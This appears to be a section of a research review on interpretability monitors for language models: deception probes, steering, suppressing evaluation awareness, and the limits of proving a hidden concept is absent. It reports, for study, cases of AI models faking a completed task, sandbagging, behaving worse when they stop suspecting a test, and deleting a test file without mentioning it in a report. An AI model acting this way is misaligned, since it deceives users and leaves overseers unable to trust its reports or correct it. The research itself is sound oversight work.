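Deception is harder to detect than a harmful request because it depends on how a model's statements compare with the information it has. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models everyday tasks in simulated applications, under pressures such as a broken file or a limit on searches. One agent had to forward a return label that it couldn't read. It created a text file with the original filename and told the user that it had sent the printable label. Another language model compared each agent's reports with its action record and labelled the misleading reports.

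To train a probe for false statements, the researchers replayed the transcripts through a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and recorded its activations. They fitted a logistic regression to the tokens of the agent's text and scored each transcript by its highest token score. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 2 percent of honest transcripts, it caught only 56.8 percent of the deceptive ones. When the threshold flagged 1 percent of honest transcripts, it caught 18.9 percent of the deceptive ones.

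AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor that must keep false alarms rare uses only the strictest ones. If the scores of honest and deceptive transcripts followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.979 would mean catching about 79 percent of deceptive transcripts at the first threshold and 71 percent at the second. The actual figures are much lower, so some honest transcripts must score unusually high. Using the highest token score may contribute, since a single suspicious-looking token is enough to give an honest transcript a high score.

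These figures describe one benchmark, and a probe can do much worse on other kinds of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's responses in role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 on reports about such trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging (doing badly at a task on purpose).

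The activations did contain the information needed to tell honest from deceptive responses in the other datasets. Yoo and Skapars found the 100 directions along which activations varied most in the role-playing data, then trained new probes on these directions with labelled examples from each of the other datasets. The new probes reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95. The original probe had failed because the direction it learned from the role-playing examples didn't separate honest from deceptive responses in those datasets.

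A probe trained only on role-playing could do nearly as well if it used the right 8 to 15 of these directions. Finding them required labelled examples from the new setting, which a developer often won't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each direction from the responses that scored highest and lowest on it, and rate how well the direction would apply to other kinds of deception. A probe using the 19 best-rated directions reached 0.881 on the trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

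### Does a monitor need a causal basis?

A detector only has to predict, so it may not need to read a concept that the model uses. The probe in *AgentDecept* supports this view. It separates deceptive from honest transcripts well, at least by AUROC, even though it reads the activations of a different model and so cannot be reading the internal state that caused the agent to deceive.

A causal concept isn't necessarily a good detector, either. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness steered the model well but detected truthfulness barely better than chance. A probe may also fail on new data for reasons unrelated to whether its concept is causal. The linear probe for cyberattacks failed on long prompts because it averaged over too many tokens, which would have diluted a causal concept just as much.

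The argument for a causal basis concerns untested changes. In the two-number network, a monitor that reads a₁ and one that reads a₂ make identical predictions, and more data of the same kind can't show which is better. If a₂ matches a₁ in only 70 percent of cases after an update to the model, the monitor that reads a₂ is right 70 percent of the time, while the one that reads a₁ is still always right if the output depends on a₁ as before. Editing the two numbers before the update shows which one the output depends on.

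Yoo and Skapars may have observed something similar. The directions that their original probe weighted most seemed to reflect surface features of the role-playing data, while those that transferred seemed to represent deception more abstractly. But they acknowledge that they didn't remove any of the directions while the model ran, so it's unknown whether the ones that transferred affect deception.

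A concept that causes deception in one setting may play no part in another, where the model deceives its users in a different way. If labelled examples from the new setting exist, measuring the monitor's errors on them tests it more directly than any causal test. The causal test is most useful when there are no such examples, as with very rare behaviour or a model that is still in training. It then gives a reason to expect the monitor to keep working, but not an error rate.

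### Readable failures that steering did not correct

Two medical studies illustrate detection without control. The first, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), examined medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually got right but sometimes got wrong. Liu sampled ten answers per question and called long wrong answers "overthinking" if the model answered the question correctly at least 60 percent of the time.

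A probe on the last token of an answer distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6 percent accuracy. This is a weak signal, since the AUROC was 0.672 and always guessing "other" would be right 66.7 percent of the time. The paper's abstract reports 71.6 percent as the balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but the balanced accuracy was 62.3 percent. A probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers was more accurate, at 81.5 percent.

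Liu then tried to correct the failures with 29 versions of steering along fixed directions, using 1,273 new questions. None reliably improved the model's accuracy. In the three versions that Liu examined more closely, the edits were strong enough to change 38 to 56 percent of the answers, but they spoiled at least as many answers as they corrected. Adding a direction common to several types of failure lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

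Timing may be part of the explanation. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer, was right only 54.4 percent of the time, with chance at 50. Most of the readable signal therefore appears while the model is answering, and it could be a consequence of the failure. Directions taken from the end of the prompt didn't help either, but they were based on a barely readable signal.

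Removing the direction for overthinking lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with computations the model needs, or that correct reasoning depends on it. The abstract calls this a LEACE experiment, but the method was simpler and only projected out the mean difference. If activations usually have a value far from zero along this direction, projecting it out changes them more than removing a random direction would, which could also explain the drop in accuracy.

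A small nonlinear network that Liu trained to edit the activations corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy by 2.8 points. A probe for correctness was also useful without editing. Its AUROC on new questions was only 0.610, but the model's accuracy rose by 5.5 points when it answered just the 60 percent of questions with the highest probe scores.

The second study is the medical triage test by Basu and colleagues, who also edited the concepts of Steerling-8B. Their other model, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised 65 of 144 dangerous cases (45 percent), while a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.982. They describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

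The gap between how well the probe detects danger and how often the model recognises it is probably much smaller. An AUROC and a share of recognised cases are different quantities, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. The model's share also depends on the keywords used to identify recognition, and a better set raised it from 45 to 73 percent. The probe may be partly detecting the source of the texts. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A detector that could only tell these two sources apart would have an AUROC of 0.83.

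The study used three of its four intervention methods on Qwen. Two of them were nearly the same edit at neighbouring layers. Both added the mean difference between dangerous cases the model had recognised and those it had missed.

| Edit | Missed cases corrected (of 79) | Recognised cases lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0 | 0 |
| Mean difference at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean difference at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 | 5 |
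| Mean difference at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean difference at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Random direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |

Strong edits along the mean difference did better than random ones, but the best of them left 60 of the 79 missed cases uncorrected. These figures also do not establish a control claim, because they omit the harmless cases. An edit that made Qwen recommend emergency care more often in general would also correct missed cases and lose few recognised ones, but it would cause more false alarms.

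The SAE result is difficult to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. However, the edit also replaced the activation with an imperfect reconstruction, which would normally change at least a few answers. Since editing either the chosen features or random ones changed no answers, the edit may not have taken effect at all. Repeating the test with an edit known to change Qwen's answers would settle this.

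Basu and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps correct errors as well as detect them. They also suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. This use would require only a detection claim, with error rates measured on the kind of messages the monitor will receive.

### Suppressing the representation of being tested

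To find out whether a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them, developers can suppress its representation of being tested and check whether its behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes such an experiment. In 100 invented scenarios, the model had an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence while nobody was logging its actions. It never took the opportunity, and in over 80 percent of its answers it mentioned that it might be in a test. Anthropic then steered it away from each of 14 vectors at every token. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between activations on pairs of prompts, for example one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario.

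Suppressing any of these vectors made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8 or 9 percent of the scenarios. For most vectors, the rate was zero or between 1 and 5 percent. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the scenarios without any edit. Suppressing ten random SAE features produced no misaligned actions, so the change wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. This control is stronger for the SAE features than for the four prompt-based vectors, because it didn't match the lengths of those vectors.

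The effect also depended on the test. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, suppression led to one or a few misaligned actions, compared with none before. In scenarios about financial crimes, there were none before or after suppression.

The experiment shows that moving activations away from these vectors can make the model behave worse, but it is weaker evidence that this happens because the model no longer suspects a test. Anthropic points out that the edit may have impaired the model's reasoning, or the vectors may combine awareness of tests with ethical concepts. A feature for suspicious content might also help the model recognise dishonest requests, so suppressing it could make the model more trusting whether or not it had suspected a test.

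A dependence claim also needs evidence from the model's ordinary operation, so Anthropic checked whether the activity of four of the features predicted how an earlier version of the model behaved without edits. Among answers that didn't mention tests, the features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance, so they may influence behaviour somewhat but explain little of its variation. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, similarly says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the results are consistent with awareness of tests affecting behaviour, but that questions about cause remain.

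Researchers can test the method on a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (notes about the kinds of values a program uses) to its code only when it recognised an evaluation. Adding a steering vector made it act during evaluations as it would in ordinary use. This confirms that suppressing evaluation awareness can work, although a harmless coding habit may be easier to uncover than a tendency that arose without deliberate training. However, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that suppressing test awareness made some open models less safe and others safer.

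Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it used three vectors, including one for awareness of tests and one for sensitivity to monitoring. The controls came from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. Suppressing the three vectors made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

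Such a small effect is hard to draw conclusions from, because the suppression may be incomplete. The main evidence that it worked is that the model mentions tests less often, but a model can still recognise tests without mentioning them. Most of the open models surveyed in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* almost never mentioned being tested in such scenarios, so even this evidence is unavailable for many models.

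The misbehaviour rate under suppression is also a poor estimate of the rate in real use, since the scenarios are still artificial and the edit creates unusual activations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 separates claims about detection from claims about dependence. It reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of tests has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

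### Why absence is the hardest claim

A few examples can show that a model has a concept, but showing that it lacks one would require covering every input and every way of representing the concept. A probe can find only the patterns it learned from its training examples. A concept missing from a dictionary can still affect the model, even if the dictionary looks complete.

Suppose a network produces the activation (10, 0.5) and behaves harmfully whenever the second number is above 0.4. A dictionary with the single direction (1, 0) reconstructs this activation as (10, 0). The reconstruction error, (0, 0.5), accounts for only 0.25 percent of the activation's squared length, but it contains everything that makes the output harmful. The usual editing method changes the score for a dictionary direction and adds the error back, so changing the score for (1, 0) would not stop the harmful behaviour.

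Anthropic found a possible case of a missing concept in Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. Text descriptions of its activations referred to a grader at about 10 percent of the tokens. The SAE had active features for rule-breaking but none for being graded. Anthropic trusts the descriptions because they mentioned grading so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn a feature for it.

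The descriptions may simply reflect the model's instructions, which said most of its reward would come from making the tests pass. Anthropic didn't test whether the idea affected the decision to delete the file. Still, an auditor with only the SAE would have found no sign of the idea.

Running the network on the rebuilt activation alone, as when computing the completeness score, can reveal such gaps. If a harmful behaviour then disappears, it may have depended on something outside the dictionary, though a poor reconstruction can also disrupt behaviour. If the behaviour remains, the dictionary contains enough to produce it on those inputs. But this check needs an input that triggers the behaviour, so it can't test for the most worrying goals, which nobody has triggered yet.

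An unlisted concept can affect a concept bottleneck model's output through leakage or a side channel, even though the output is meant to depend only on the scores of listed concepts.

Tests of behaviour have a similar limit. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3 percent, because a model with that rate would show no misbehaviour in about 5 percent of such tests. If it misbehaves in none of 10,000 trials, the bound falls to about 0.03 percent, but only for inputs like those in the trials.

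Developers can more easily defend a claim that they looked for something and didn't find it than a claim that it isn't there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no long-term strategic deception. It also raises the company's assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on an incomplete understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly.

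A search that finds nothing is more reassuring the more often the method finds concepts that are present. Researchers can measure this detection rate by planting goals in a model, as in the audits of Claude Haiku 3.5. Suppose we initially think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 95 percent of planted goals, a search that finds nothing should lower our estimate to about 0.6 percent. If it finds 15 percent, roughly the best rate in those audits, our estimate should fall only to 8.6 percent. These figures may be too optimistic, since planted goals may be easier to find than goals that develop during ordinary training.
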